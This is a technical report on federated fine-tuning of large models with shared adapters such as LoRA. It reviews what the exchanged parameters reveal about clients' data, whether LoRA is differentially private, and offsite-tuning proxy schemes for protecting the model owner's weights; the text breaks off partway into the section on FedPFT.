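# Federated fine-tuning with shared adapters: what the exchanged parameters reveal and how they can be stolen

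## How several parties fine-tune one model without pooling their data

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations adapt one large pretrained model together while each keeps its training data on its own machines. Fine-tuning means further training a model that has already learned from a broad body of material (the *base model*) on examples from a particular job, such as discharge letters or loan applications. In each cycle, the participants, or *clients*, do part of this training locally and send the resulting numbers, called *updates*, to a coordinating *server*, which combines them and sends the result back. With large models, an update usually covers only an *adapter*, a small set of trained parameters added to a base model whose own weights stay frozen.

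The law prevents hospitals and banks from copying their records into one place and training there, which would be simpler. *FedPETuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the American health privacy law HIPAA as reasons. Each institution could train alone, but a hospital would then have only its own patients' data to train on. *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites a loss of up to 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, when clients tune separately rather than together.

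Trade secrets have much the same effect as privacy law. Drug companies hold decades of measurements showing how candidate molecules sit in their target proteins, and would rather not show them to competitors. The main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 of them contain an approved or investigational drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. Five companies, among them AbbVie and Takeda, therefore used Apheris' federated software to fine-tune the protein model OpenFold3 jointly, on 20,167 private structures that never left their owners. On 1,056 held-out structures the share of correctly placed drug molecules rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, as Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports, and the joint model beat every model tuned on a single company's data. So the gain from federating can be large. (Apheris writes of "model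 parameters" in general, and does not describe what the companies exchanged as adapters.)

Training a large base model is expensive, and its owner cannot take the weights back after sharing them. Owners therefore tend to keep the weights and ask customers to send in their data, which the hospital cannot do. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) point out in *Offsite-Tuning* that ordinary federated learning lets clients keep their data but does not protect the model, because every client receives a full copy. Many clients could not use the copy anyway. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 350 GB of GPU memory just to store the weights and run the model, even without training.

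### One federated round

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard protocols, with mobile phones in mind. Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and the participating clients hold $n$ in total. Let $w_t$ be the shared parameters at the start of round $t$, and let $F_k(w)$ be client $k$'s loss, the average error of a model with parameters $w$ on that client's examples.

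In the simpler protocol, *FedSGD*, a round goes like this:

1. The server selects some or all of the clients and sends them $w_t$.
2. Each client runs its examples through the model and computes the gradient $g_k = \nabla F_k(w_t)$, a list with one number per parameter showing how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly.
3. Each client sends $g_k$ to the server. The examples stay behind.
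4. The server averages the gradients, giving each client a weight in proportion to its data, and takes one step downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, the length of the step. Three clients with 600, 300 and 100 examples would get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

One step per round is slow when every round means sending the update over a network. In *FedAvg*, the second protocol, each client keeps going. It starts from $w_t$, takes many gradient steps on small batches of its own data, and sends the parameters it ends up with, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages parameters instead of gradients:

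$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

In each round, a client takes $E\,n_k/B$ local steps, where $E$ is the number of passes over the local data, $n_k$ the number of local examples and $B$ the batch size. A client with 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps before it reports. McMahan and colleagues found that taking many local steps per round cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how the drug companies combined their models much more often, every 10 optimizer steps. Their updates were roughly 2 GB, and each round had to wait for the slowest company.

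McMahan and colleagues averaged the parameters of two small digit-recognition networks, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated clients always start a round from the same $w_t$, which is why averaging their parameters works.

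Privacy depends on how much the server can work out from each message. If a FedAvg client takes a single step over all its data, the two protocols are equivalent, because the server can subtract the client's new weights from $w_t$ and divide by $\eta$ to get $g_k$ exactly. After 240 steps, the server has only the starting and final weights, and their difference combines the gradients from all the steps.

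McMahan and colleagues observed that an update can never contain more information than the data used to compute it, and expected it to contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it still allows an update to contain all the information in the data. Their footnote describes a model that takes as input a list of which words occur in a text. The gradient is non-zero only for the words that occur, so a server reading it learns exactly which words the user typed. They thought larger, denser models would be harder to attack, but they did not rule out attacks, and they wrote that clients must still place some trust in the server.

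### What an adapter consists of

In either protocol, $w$ can be a few added parameters instead of the whole model. The clients then keep the base model fixed and apply the same steps to the added parameters. In this report, "adapter" means any such set of parameters, the same broad sense used in the software paper *Adapters* (2023). Adapter designs differ in where the new parameters go.

The oldest of the common designs is the *bottleneck adapter* of Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*. It is a small two-layer network which they insert twice into each layer of a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. The module takes the $d$ numbers that represent a token (a word or piece of a word) at that point, projects them down to a much smaller number $m$, applies a nonlinear function, and projects back up to $d$.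 It then adds the result to what came in:

$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

The added term is close to zero when the module's parameters start near zero, so training begins from a model that behaves like the original. Each module has $2md + d + m$ parameters, including the constant terms. Houlsby and colleagues found that adapters scored 80.0 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and full fine-tuning scored 80.4. The adapters required training only 3.6% as many parameters per task.

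*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no new layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and learn a change to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The *rank* $r$ limits the change to at most $r$ independent directions, however many examples the client trains on. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, not $W_0$. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero at first and the model again starts out unchanged. After training, the owner can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and run the model at its original speed. Anyone who has both $W_0$ and the merged matrix can recover $BA$ by subtraction.

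A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. A LoRA module for it has $r(d + k)$ parameters. At rank 8, the example setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 parameters, or 0.39% of the matrix. Leaving most matrices without a module shrinks the total further. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, which reduced the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

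*Prompt tuning* leaves even the weight matrices unchanged. A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a few extra vectors in front of these and train only the extra ones. These vectors need not correspond to any real word, so they are called a "soft prompt". For a model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. With a model of that size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, but it lagged with smaller models.

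Put an adapter into FedAvg and the round hardly changes. In the version that Zhang and colleagues describe, every client has a copy of the base model before training starts. The server sends out the current adapter, each client attaches it to its copy, trains the adapter on local data and returns it, and the server takes the weighted average as before. (With LoRA there is a wrinkle. The server averages the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately, and the product of two averages is not in general the average of the products, so the clients do not get quite the change that averaging full weights would have given them.)

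Shared adapters were first attractive because they saved bandwidth. *Conquering the Communication Constraints to Enable Large Pre-Trained Models in Federated Learning* (Sun, Khalid and colleagues, 2022) cut traffic for an image model of 86 million parameters from 328 MB to 0.68 MB per client per round. Zhang and colleagues measured a 141-fold reduction with LoRA on a small language model, though the average score across six tasks was about two points lower (81.0 against 83.1). There was also hope that adapters might protect the data, but that is a separate claim from saving bandwidth.

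Training with adapters still requires a copy of the base model on every client's machine. An owner who objects to this usually sends clients a compressed stand-in, called the *proxy model*. Clients fine-tune the proxy, and the owner then puts the trained parameters back into the full model, a step known as *plug-in*.

### Who receives what

Both the clients' data and the owner's model are at risk. Three kinds of party receive parameters from which they might try to recover one or the other, and some are better placed to do so than others.

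| Receiver | What reaches it | What it might go after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Server | Each client's update, in every round | The training examples of a particular client |
| Fellow client | The combined adapter in every round, plus the base model or a proxy for it | Other clients' data, or the owner's model |
| Outsider | The finished adapter, once | Records in the training data, or free use of the adapter |

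The server can learn the most about the clients' data, because it knows which client sent each update and what parameters that client started from. The model owner often runs the server, in which case the server already has the model and has no need to steal it. A client sees the other clients' updates only in combination, but if there are just two clients, each can subtract its own contribution to recover the other's. An outsider sees the least, a single set of parameters after many rounds of averaging, but may have unlimited time to study it.

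The privacy risk also depends on whether the server follows the protocol. An *honest-but-curious* server follows it but analyses everything it receives. A *malicious* server alters the model or adapter it sends out so that the returned updates reveal more. A system can be safe against the first kind and highly vulnerable to the second, so a claim that it "protects privacy" means little without knowing which kind its designers assumed.

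One recurring defence is *secure aggregation*, cryptography that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. The other is *differential privacy*, which guarantees that no single record can change the output by more than a set amount. Clients or the server obtain this guarantee by adding random noise, which reduces accuracy. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) reports that LoRA also loses accuracy this way, especially in image models.

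There are three views on how well this arrangement works. The first is that exchanging only adapters protects the data. Zhang and colleagues concluded this from their own attack experiments, and *FATE-LLM* (Fan, Kang and colleagues, 2023) is an industrial system built around the exchange, with optional secure aggregation and differential privacy. The second is that giving clients a compressed copy protects the owner's model while the clients keep their data. Xiao and colleagues set out this view, and *FedPFT* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2024) and *FedProxy* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) have since developed it. The third is that the exchanged parameters carry the information the exchange is meant to hide, because an adapter must encode something about the data to be useful, and a compressed copy must encode something about the model.

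Some papers contain more than one of these views. Sun and colleagues write that federated learning "inherently ensures data privacy" and, two sentences later, that an adversary could reconstruct training data from shared gradients.

Much of the disagreement is about how much of a patient's record survives in a rank-8 update, whether it still survives after a large batch or a few hundred local steps, and whether the answer changes if the server cheats. It is also disputed whether someone who has only the finished adapter can tell whose records were used to train it. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the owner's model is difficult because of the design itself. The proxy has to resemble the full model closely enough to train against, but not so closely that the client no longer needs the original. Experiments have to determine whether any proxy manages both, and what drawbacks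 come with the noise and encryption that might protect the records.

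## The case that exchanging only adapters protects the data

People who hold this view point out that the records stay in the hospital, along with nearly everything the client computes from them. Zhang and colleagues add that the adapter parameters that leave are too few for anyone to rebuild the records. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2026), in *Lora Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, argue that a common form of LoRA is differentially private even without added noise. The first claim can be checked from the system's design, but the second has to be tested with attacks and the third needs a proof.

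### FATE-LLM

Fan and colleagues at WeBank, a Chinese online bank, released FATE-LLM in April 2023 as part of FATE, an existing open-source system for federated learning. FATE-LLM has four training procedures, called "trainers", for clients and servers with different models.

| Trainer | Who has which model | What a client sends | What comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedHomoLLM | All clients have the same model | Its adapter | The combined adapter |
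| FedHeteroLLM | Clients have models of different sizes, and each distils its own into a "mentee" model | The mentee's adapter or soft prompt | The combined version |
| FedCoLLM | Clients have a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the server a 65-billion one | The small model's adapter | A small model that has also learned from the large one |
| FedOST | The server has the full model, clients a proxy | Two small trained parts of the model | The combined parts |

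Distilling a model means training another one to reproduce its outputs. In all four cases the client sends only an adapter or a soft prompt, never a record or a full set of weights. FedOST is a federated form of offsite-tuning, which is also meant to protect the owner's model.

Fan and colleagues add a "privacy hub", a set of protections that operators can switch on. It includes secure aggregation, differential privacy and multi-party computation, which uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. It also has FedIPR, a watermarking scheme for proving ownership. The paper includes secure aggregation in its descriptions of FedHeteroLLM and FedOST but does not mention it for the other two trainers. The protection FATE-LLM provides can therefore differ considerably between installations.

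Their experiment uses the simplest arrangement. Two clients each had a copy of ChatGLM-6B, a model with about six billion parameters, and 57,000 examples from AdvertiseGen, a dataset for writing advertisements. They tuned for five epochs. With LoRA, the parameters to exchange came to 3.6 MB, compared with 6,173 MB for the full model, or 0.058%. (These are probably millions of parameters and not megabytes, since six billion parameters take up about 12 GB at the usual two bytes each. The ratio is the same either way.)

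Fan and colleagues compared the federated model with one tuned on the pooled data and with what each client achieved alone. They scored the advertisements by their overlap with reference texts: single words for Rouge-1, word pairs for Rouge-2, the longest common sequence for Rouge-L, and runs of up to four words for BLEU-4. With LoRA, the scores were:

| Metric | Client 1 alone | Client 2 alone | Federated | Pooled data |
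| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rouge-1 | 31.824 | 31.764 | 32.331 | 32.384 |
| Rouge-2 | 7.849 | 7.765 | 7.740 | 8.150 |
| Rouge-L | 25.408 | 25.404 | 25.600 | 25.830 |
| BLEU-4 | 8.340 | 8.366 | 8.344 | 8.730 |

The federated model outscored the better client by half a point on Rouge-1 and 0.2 points on Rouge-L. It scored between the two clients on BLEU-4 and below both on Rouge-2. With P-Tuning v2, a soft-prompt method with an update about eight times as large, the federated model beat both clients on every metric, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. These differences are small, and Fan and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs.

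The gains may be small because Fan and colleagues split one dataset at random, so both clients had plenty of examples of the same kind and little to learn from each other. The drug companies that tuned OpenFold3 together gained far more.

Fan and colleagues did not test the system against any privacy attack. They measured the size of the updates and the quality of the text, and they base their claim that the system preserves privacy on its design and on the methods in the hub. With only two clients, secure aggregation could not have hidden much from either one. Fan and colleagues list as future work how to tune one party's private model on another party's private data without compromising either.

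Researchers still build on the software. *FATE-LLM by FederatedAI*, SourcePulse's automated profile of the code repository, showed that the code had last changed about a month before the profile's latest check, with no new issues or pull requests in the thirty days before that check. Some of the newer methods are no longer based on adapters. In *FedCoT* (2025), clients randomly perturb their prompts, and a large model's step-by-step explanations then help to train the clients' small models. In *PPC-GPT* (2025), a large model generates synthetic examples for pruning and retraining a smaller one. Both methods have built-in privacy mechanisms, whereas the original trainers left most such mechanisms to the operator.

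### The attack in FedPETuning

Zhang and colleagues did attack the updates. They used DLG, short for "deep leakage from gradients", which Zhu and colleagues devised in 2019. The attacker has the model and a client's gradient $g$. It makes up an input $x'$ and a label $y'$, computes the gradient that they would have produced, and keeps adjusting them to bring that gradient closer to $g$:

$$\min_{x',\,y'} \left\| \nabla F(x', y') - g \right\|^2$$

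If the match is good, $x'$ may be close to the client's real input. For text, the attacker adjusts the vectors that represent tokens, then finds the real token nearest to each one.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, using 128 examples from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They compared full fine-tuning with four methods that train fewer parameters: bottleneck adapters, LoRA, prefix tuning (trainable vectors in front of the input) and BitFit (which changes only the constant terms already in the model). The attack's precision, roughly the share of recovered words that were in the client's text, was 40.7% lower on average with the four methods than with full fine-tuning.

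This is the best direct evidence for the position in its early literature, but it shows reduced leakage rather than none. Bottleneck adapters leaked the most of the four. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the inserted layers "remember" the input more easily because they encode it separately.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main one, that there are too few parameters to work from. In their measurements, prefix tuning cut traffic 12-fold and bottleneck adapters cut it 60-fold. Clients using prefix tuning therefore sent about five times as many numbers, but the bottleneck adapters leaked more. The number of parameters can't be all that matters, and their position in the model seems to matter too.

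With full fine-tuning, DLG also got clearly worse as the batch grew, because the attacker had more text to reconstruct at once, but with the smaller sets of parameters, the results changed little with batch size. Zhang and colleagues count this in favour of adapters, since a phone or a small clinic may not have the memory for large batches.

The test helped the attacker by giving it gradients. In the paper's FedAvg experiments, clients instead send the parameters they have after a full pass over their data, which mix many gradients together. But the attack was limited in other ways. DLG is a general attack that does not use the particular structure of an adapter's gradient, and the attacker did not alter the model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test larger models. Researchers have since built inversion attacks specifically for adapters, and DLG's poor performance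 is little evidence of how well those would work.

### Equations and unknowns

Zhang and colleagues write that reconstruction becomes "intractable" with so few parameters. Counting equations and unknowns makes this idea precise. Each number in the update gives an equation that the server's guess must satisfy, and the unknowns are the vectors that represent the client's tokens. If there are many more unknowns than equations, many different batches could have produced the same update, and the server cannot tell which of them is real.

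RoBERTa-base represents each token with 768 numbers, so a batch of 32 texts with 128 tokens each has 4,096 tokens and 3,145,728 unknowns. Full fine-tuning gives the server about 125 million equations, or 40 for every unknown. If the client instead uses rank-8 LoRA on two attention matrices in each of the model's 12 layers, the adapter has 294,912 parameters. Only half of these help the server at the first step, because the gradient for $A$ is $B^\top G$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, and $B$ starts at zero. This leaves 147,456 equations, or one for every 21 unknowns.

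So the argument is sound for this batch if the unknowns can take any value. But it depends heavily on batch size. A single sentence of 20 tokens has 15,360 unknowns, and the same LoRA update gives the server almost ten equations per unknown.

The bigger problem is that tokens can take only a limited set of values. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 entries, so each token takes about 16 bits to specify, and all 4,096 tokens take about 64,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. The update's 147,456 numbers, at two bytes each, take up 295 kilobytes, more than thirty times the space the text needs. Counting parameters therefore cannot rule out that the update contains the text and that a server could find it, though it does not prove either. If the only obstacle is that the search is hard, a better search may overcome it.

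Sun and colleagues make a more modest claim, that adapters add no privacy risk beyond what federated learning already has. LoRA's gradients are $B^\top G$ and $GA^\top$, and in full fine-tuning the server has the full gradient $G$ and could compute both from it. LoRA's gradients therefore cannot reveal more than the full gradient does at the same point in training. This argument does not apply to bottleneck adapters, because they are new layers whose gradients the server cannot compute from $G$ alone.

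Sun and colleagues also point out that training fewer parameters takes less memory, so clients can use larger batches, which make inversion harder. This is reasonable, but they did not test it with an attack. Batch size is also limited by how much data a client has, so a client with forty records cannot use a batch of four hundred, even if it has enough memory.

### Whether LoRA is private by design

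Differential privacy would settle the matter if LoRA provided it, because the guarantee holds against every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

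$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, someone who sees the output can hardly tell which of the two datasets produced it. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi think the random starting values of $A$ already supply enough randomness for this.

They consider a version of LoRA in which $A$ keeps its starting values and the client trains only $B$. If $G_t$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix at step $t$, the gradient for $B$ is $G_t A^\top$. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the weights are

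$$W_T = W_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t A^\top A$$

Without the factor $A^\top A$ this would be ordinary fine-tuning. When the entries of $A$ are independent normal draws with variance $1/r$, that factor is on average the identity matrix $I$, so each term splits into the true gradient and something that looks like noise:

$$G_t A^\top A = G_t + G_t (A^\top A - I)$$

The variance of the second part is proportional to $1/r$, so a lower rank means more noise. In wide matrices, each row of the second part is close to Gaussian, like the noise in DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for differentially private training.

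Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's theorem needs several assumptions. $A$ must be random, frozen and secret, and the client may release only the final model. No single example may have a gradient with a norm above $C$, and the loss must be smooth, meaning that gradients change at most $\beta$ times as fast as the weights. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the sum of the gradients over all steps, every eigenvalue of $\mathcal{G}\mathcal{G}^\top$ must be at least some positive number $\bar\lambda$. Finally, with batches of $b$ examples, the quantity

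$$\Gamma = \frac{\eta\beta\, b\, \bar\lambda}{4 C^2 T\left((1+\eta\beta)^T - 1\right)}$$

must be greater than 1. If it is above 5/2, LoRA on $L$ matrices with $d$ rows each is private with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{rLd}{2\Gamma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2rLd \log(1/\delta)}}{\Gamma}$$

The condition on $\Gamma$ can be met only with large batches. The smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{G}\mathcal{G}^\top$ cannot be larger than the average one, which is at most $T^2C^2/d$, and $(1+\eta\beta)^T - 1$ is at least $T\eta\beta$. Substituting both bounds gives $\Gamma \le b/4d$, so a batch needs more than four times as many examples as the matrix has rows. In the smallest GPT-2 model, where $d$ is 768, that is over 3,072 examples, and the formula for $\varepsilon$ requires over 7,680. Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's own experiments with this model used batches of 8 and 16, so without added noise, their theorem does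 not cover the models they trained.

The experiments still show how LoRA does against an ordinary membership inference attack. The measure is AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a training record above one from outside the training set, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. On the Enron emails, the AUC was 0.876 with full fine-tuning, 0.757 with LoRA and 0.614 with LoRA and a frozen $A$. On PubMed articles, the figures were 0.929, 0.816 and 0.546.

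On the third dataset, Penn Treebank, LoRA hardly helped (0.963, 0.961 and 0.952). Even with $A$ frozen, an attacker who accepted false alarms on 1% of records outside the training set could identify 55.6% of the training records. Differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$ would limit this to about 2.7%. The models with a frozen $A$ were also worse at predicting text on all three datasets, so part of the protection probably comes from the fact that they learned less.

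#### A server that knows the random matrix

In federated training, the server normally knows $A$ because it sends out the starting adapter, and when $A$ is frozen, averaging the clients' $B$ matrices makes sense only if they all use the same $A$. If a client takes one step over all its data, the update $GA^\top$ is, to a server that knows $A$, a fixed function of the data with no randomness. A server that also knows all but one of the client's records can compute the update with and without a suspected record and check which result matches the update it received, so the update does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$.

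A server that chooses $A$ has even more control. If it puts a single 1 in each row of $A$ and zeros elsewhere, $GA^\top$ is an exact copy of $r$ columns of the full gradient. The theorem excludes both situations by assuming that $A$ is random and secret, so it guarantees no protection against the server, which sees more than any other party.

Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA and Privacy*, prove that LoRA is not private in general, even towards an outsider who sees only the finished model. They show that when a gradient matrix is multiplied by $A^\top A$, there are always neighbouring datasets whose results an observer can tell apart with certainty. This covers LoRA with a frozen $A$ and the first step of standard LoRA.

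The reason is that $A^\top A$ is symmetric. Take a toy gradient with two rows, and suppose that adding one record doubles the second row. Without the record and with it, the observer sees

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&s\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\q&s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}p&q\\2q&2s\end{pmatrix}$$

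The observer doesn't know the random values $p$, $q$ and $s$, but only has to check whether the top right and bottom left entries are equal. (The probability that $q$ is exactly zero is zero.) This comparison is impossible when the gradient has a single row. For that case, Hu, Düngler and colleagues prove that the random matrix gives differential privacy by itself, as long as one record changes the gradient's direction only slightly. But the matrices that LoRA adapts have hundreds or thousands of rows.

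Malekmohammadi and Farnadi reach the opposite conclusion, but their proof fails at its last step. They first show that $\mathcal{G}A^\top$ is private under their assumptions. They then multiply it by $A$ to get the released weights and treat this as post-processing, which cannot weaken differential privacy. That rule applies only to operations that do not reuse the procedure's hidden randomness, and here $A$ is the hidden randomness.

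Hu, Düngler and colleagues also tested an attack on models trained with CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. In 2,000 trials, the attacker tried to tell whether a record it had specially chosen was in the training data. The AUC was above 0.996 at every rank from 16 to 512. This attacker also knows every other training record, and differential privacy has to withstand attackers of this kind. Real attackers usually know much less, so these results are compatible with LoRA's lower leakage in ordinary membership tests.

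### Adapters with added noise

The randomness in LoRA helps somewhat to protect the data when the client also adds noise. Hu, Düngler and colleagues analyse a client that adds Gaussian noise to the gradient and then multiplies it by $A^\top A$. A random projection of rank $r$ keeps only about $r/k$ of the squared difference that one record makes to the gradient, where $k$ is the number of columns. At rank 8 with 4,096 columns, this is about 0.2%. The same amount of noise can therefore give a stronger privacy guarantee than in full fine-tuning.

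The proof holds the projection $A$ fixed, so this gain remains even if the server knows $A$, provided that $A$ was random. A server that chose $A$ could tailor it to a target record, leaving only the noise to protect the client.

Experiments by Sun and colleagues support this. They trained an image model on CIFAR-100 with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\delta = 0.001$. The noise reduced the accuracy of full fine-tuning from 92.1% to 77.6%, but when they trained only the constant terms, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.0%. With noise, bottleneck adapters and prompts were also more accurate than full fine-tuning, by about a percentage point. In a similar test on video, the differences were smaller and bottleneck adapters were slightly less accurate than full fine-tuning (85.6% against 86.3%). A small update helps here because the noise affects fewer parameters, which is a better-supported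 reason to prefer adapters than the idea that nobody can read them.

None of these experiments tests the case hospitals and banks would care about most, in which a server knows $A$ but not the other records and sees a client's adapter from a current large model over many rounds. DLG is too weak an attack and RoBERTa-base too small a model to stand in for that case, and an attacker who already has all but one of the records is too strong. Some designers of newer systems no longer assume that sharing only adapters protects the data. Wen, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix*, write that sending adapters to a server "risks serious privacy leakage", and they build differential privacy into their method.

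## The case for sending clients a compressed model instead of the full one

Even if adapters revealed nothing about clients' records, sharing only adapters would not protect the base model from being copied, because clients still need its full weights to train. Xiao and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $4 million, and an owner who has spent that much will not want to give every client a copy. Their compressed proxy model is meant to show roughly how the trainable parameters should change, but to perform too poorly to replace the original.

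### Offsite-tuning and FedOT

Xiao and colleagues designed offsite-tuning for one owner and one client. They split the model into a few layers at the start, $\mathcal{A}_1$, a long middle part, $\mathcal{E}$, and a few layers at the end, $\mathcal{A}_2$. The procedure has four steps:

1. The owner compresses the middle part $\mathcal{E}$ into a smaller one, $\mathcal{E}^*$, the "emulator".
2. The owner sends the client $\mathcal{A}_1$, $\mathcal{E}^*$ and $\mathcal{A}_2$, which together make up the proxy model.
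3. The client trains $\mathcal{A}_1$ and $\mathcal{A}_2$ on its own records and leaves $\mathcal{E}^*$ frozen.
4. The client returns the trained outer layers, and the owner plugs them in around the original $\mathcal{E}$.

Xiao and colleagues call the outer layers the "adapter", although they belong to the original model. The client doesn't need the real middle part because approximate gradients are enough. The gradient for $\mathcal{A}_1$ passes back through the emulator, and $\mathcal{A}_2$ learns from the emulator's output. If the emulator $\mathcal{E}^*$ resembles the real middle part $\mathcal{E}$, the outer layers change roughly as they would in the full model.

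To build the emulator, the owner keeps $k$ of the $m$ middle layers at roughly even intervals and drops the rest. The kept layers are at positions $\lfloor j(m-1)/(k-1) \rfloor$ for $j = 0, \dots, k-1$, which always include the first and the last. GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, has 48 layers. With two trainable layers at each end, 44 remain in the middle, and Xiao and colleagues kept 16 of them. They then distilled the emulator on general text, adjusting its weights to reduce the mean squared difference between its output and that of the original 44 layers.

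They set three conditions for success. The plugged-in model must do better than the untuned one, or the tuning was pointless. It must also do better than the tuned proxy, or the client could simply keep the proxy. And it should come close to ordinary fine-tuning of the full model. For GPT2-XL, they measured accuracy on question-answering tests and perplexity on WikiText, where a lower number means better prediction:

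| GPT2-XL | OpenBookQA | WebQuestions | SciQ | WikiText perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model, untuned | 23.0% | 1.5% | 83.2% | 20.44 |
| Proxy, tuned by the client | 24.0% | 18.9% | 92.7% | 17.64 |
| Full model after plug-in | 28.2% | 19.9% | 93.2% | 14.94 |
| Full model, fine-tuned directly | 30.0% | 26.4% | 92.5% | 13.58 |

OpenBookQA and WikiText meet all three conditions fairly well. But on SciQ the tuned proxy is only half a point behind the plugged-in model, and on WebQuestions it is one point behind, while direct fine-tuning is far ahead of both. The gap nearly disappeared in image recognition, where the tuned proxy of the vision model CLIP scored 99.11% on CIFAR-10 and the plugged-in model scored 99.13%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these image tests are too easy to show a difference between large and small models. That is plausible, but a client with an easy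 task would still have little reason to go back to the owner.

The gap was much wider with OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Its tuned proxy scored 27.9% on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, and the plugged-in model scored 52.1%. Xiao and colleagues lacked the resources to distil this emulator, so the client received 22 of the 32 original layers unaltered. They also lacked the resources to fine-tune the full model, so they did not test their third condition at this size.

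Distillation improves the proxy more than it improves the plugged-in model. Without it, GPT2-XL's perplexity on WikiText was 30.48 for the proxy and 19.69 after plug-in. With it, perplexity was 17.64 and 14.94, so the owner's advantage shrank from 10.8 points to 2.7. Xiao and colleagues also tried compressing the middle part by removing individual weights or storing them at lower precision. They chose to drop whole layers instead because neither method left a significant gap between the proxy and the plugged-in model.

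Clients also save memory and time. Training a compressed GPT2-XL with LoRA modules in its outer layers took 7.2 GB of GPU memory, compared with 39.9 GB for full fine-tuning, and ran 6.5 times as fast. Much of that gain comes from LoRA. Compared with using LoRA on the full model, compression cut memory use by a factor of 2.4 and made training about three times as fast. The savings may not be enough for the largest models, because a third of GPT-3's weights would still take up about 117 GB.

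The client's data is no safer than in the adapter schemes, because the client still sends parameters that it trained on its records. Without LoRA, these parameters are entire layers. For GPT2-XL they total 123 million, compared with 410,000 with LoRA, so it is hard to argue that the update is too small to reveal anything. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out leaks of either the data or the model.

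The method extends easily to several clients. Each client trains the outer layers on its own records, the server averages the results as in FedAvg, and the owner plugs the final average into the full model. This is FedOT, which *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (2025) lists with FATE-LLM as a federated version of offsite-tuning.

### Federated Proxy Fine-Tuning

Peng and colleagues see two weaknesses in FedOT. Most layers of the full model never change, because the proxy has no trainable counterpart for them. As training continues, the outer layers also adapt to a fixed emulator, so the proxy's gradients drift further from those the full model would produce. Their method, *Federated Proxy Fine-Tuning* (FedPFT), keeps every layer but makes most of them thinner, and realigns the proxy with the full model during training.

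#### Which neurons to remove

Each Transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. If the model represents a token with $d$ numbers, attention has about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward part about $8d^2$. Removing feed-forward neurons therefore shrinks the model the most, and leaves the attention matrices at their original size. Clients can train those matrices in the compressed model, and the owner can copy the changes directly into the same layers of the full model.

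The output of the feed-forward part is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i} \text{gelu}(x \cdot u_i + b_i)\, w_i + b'$$

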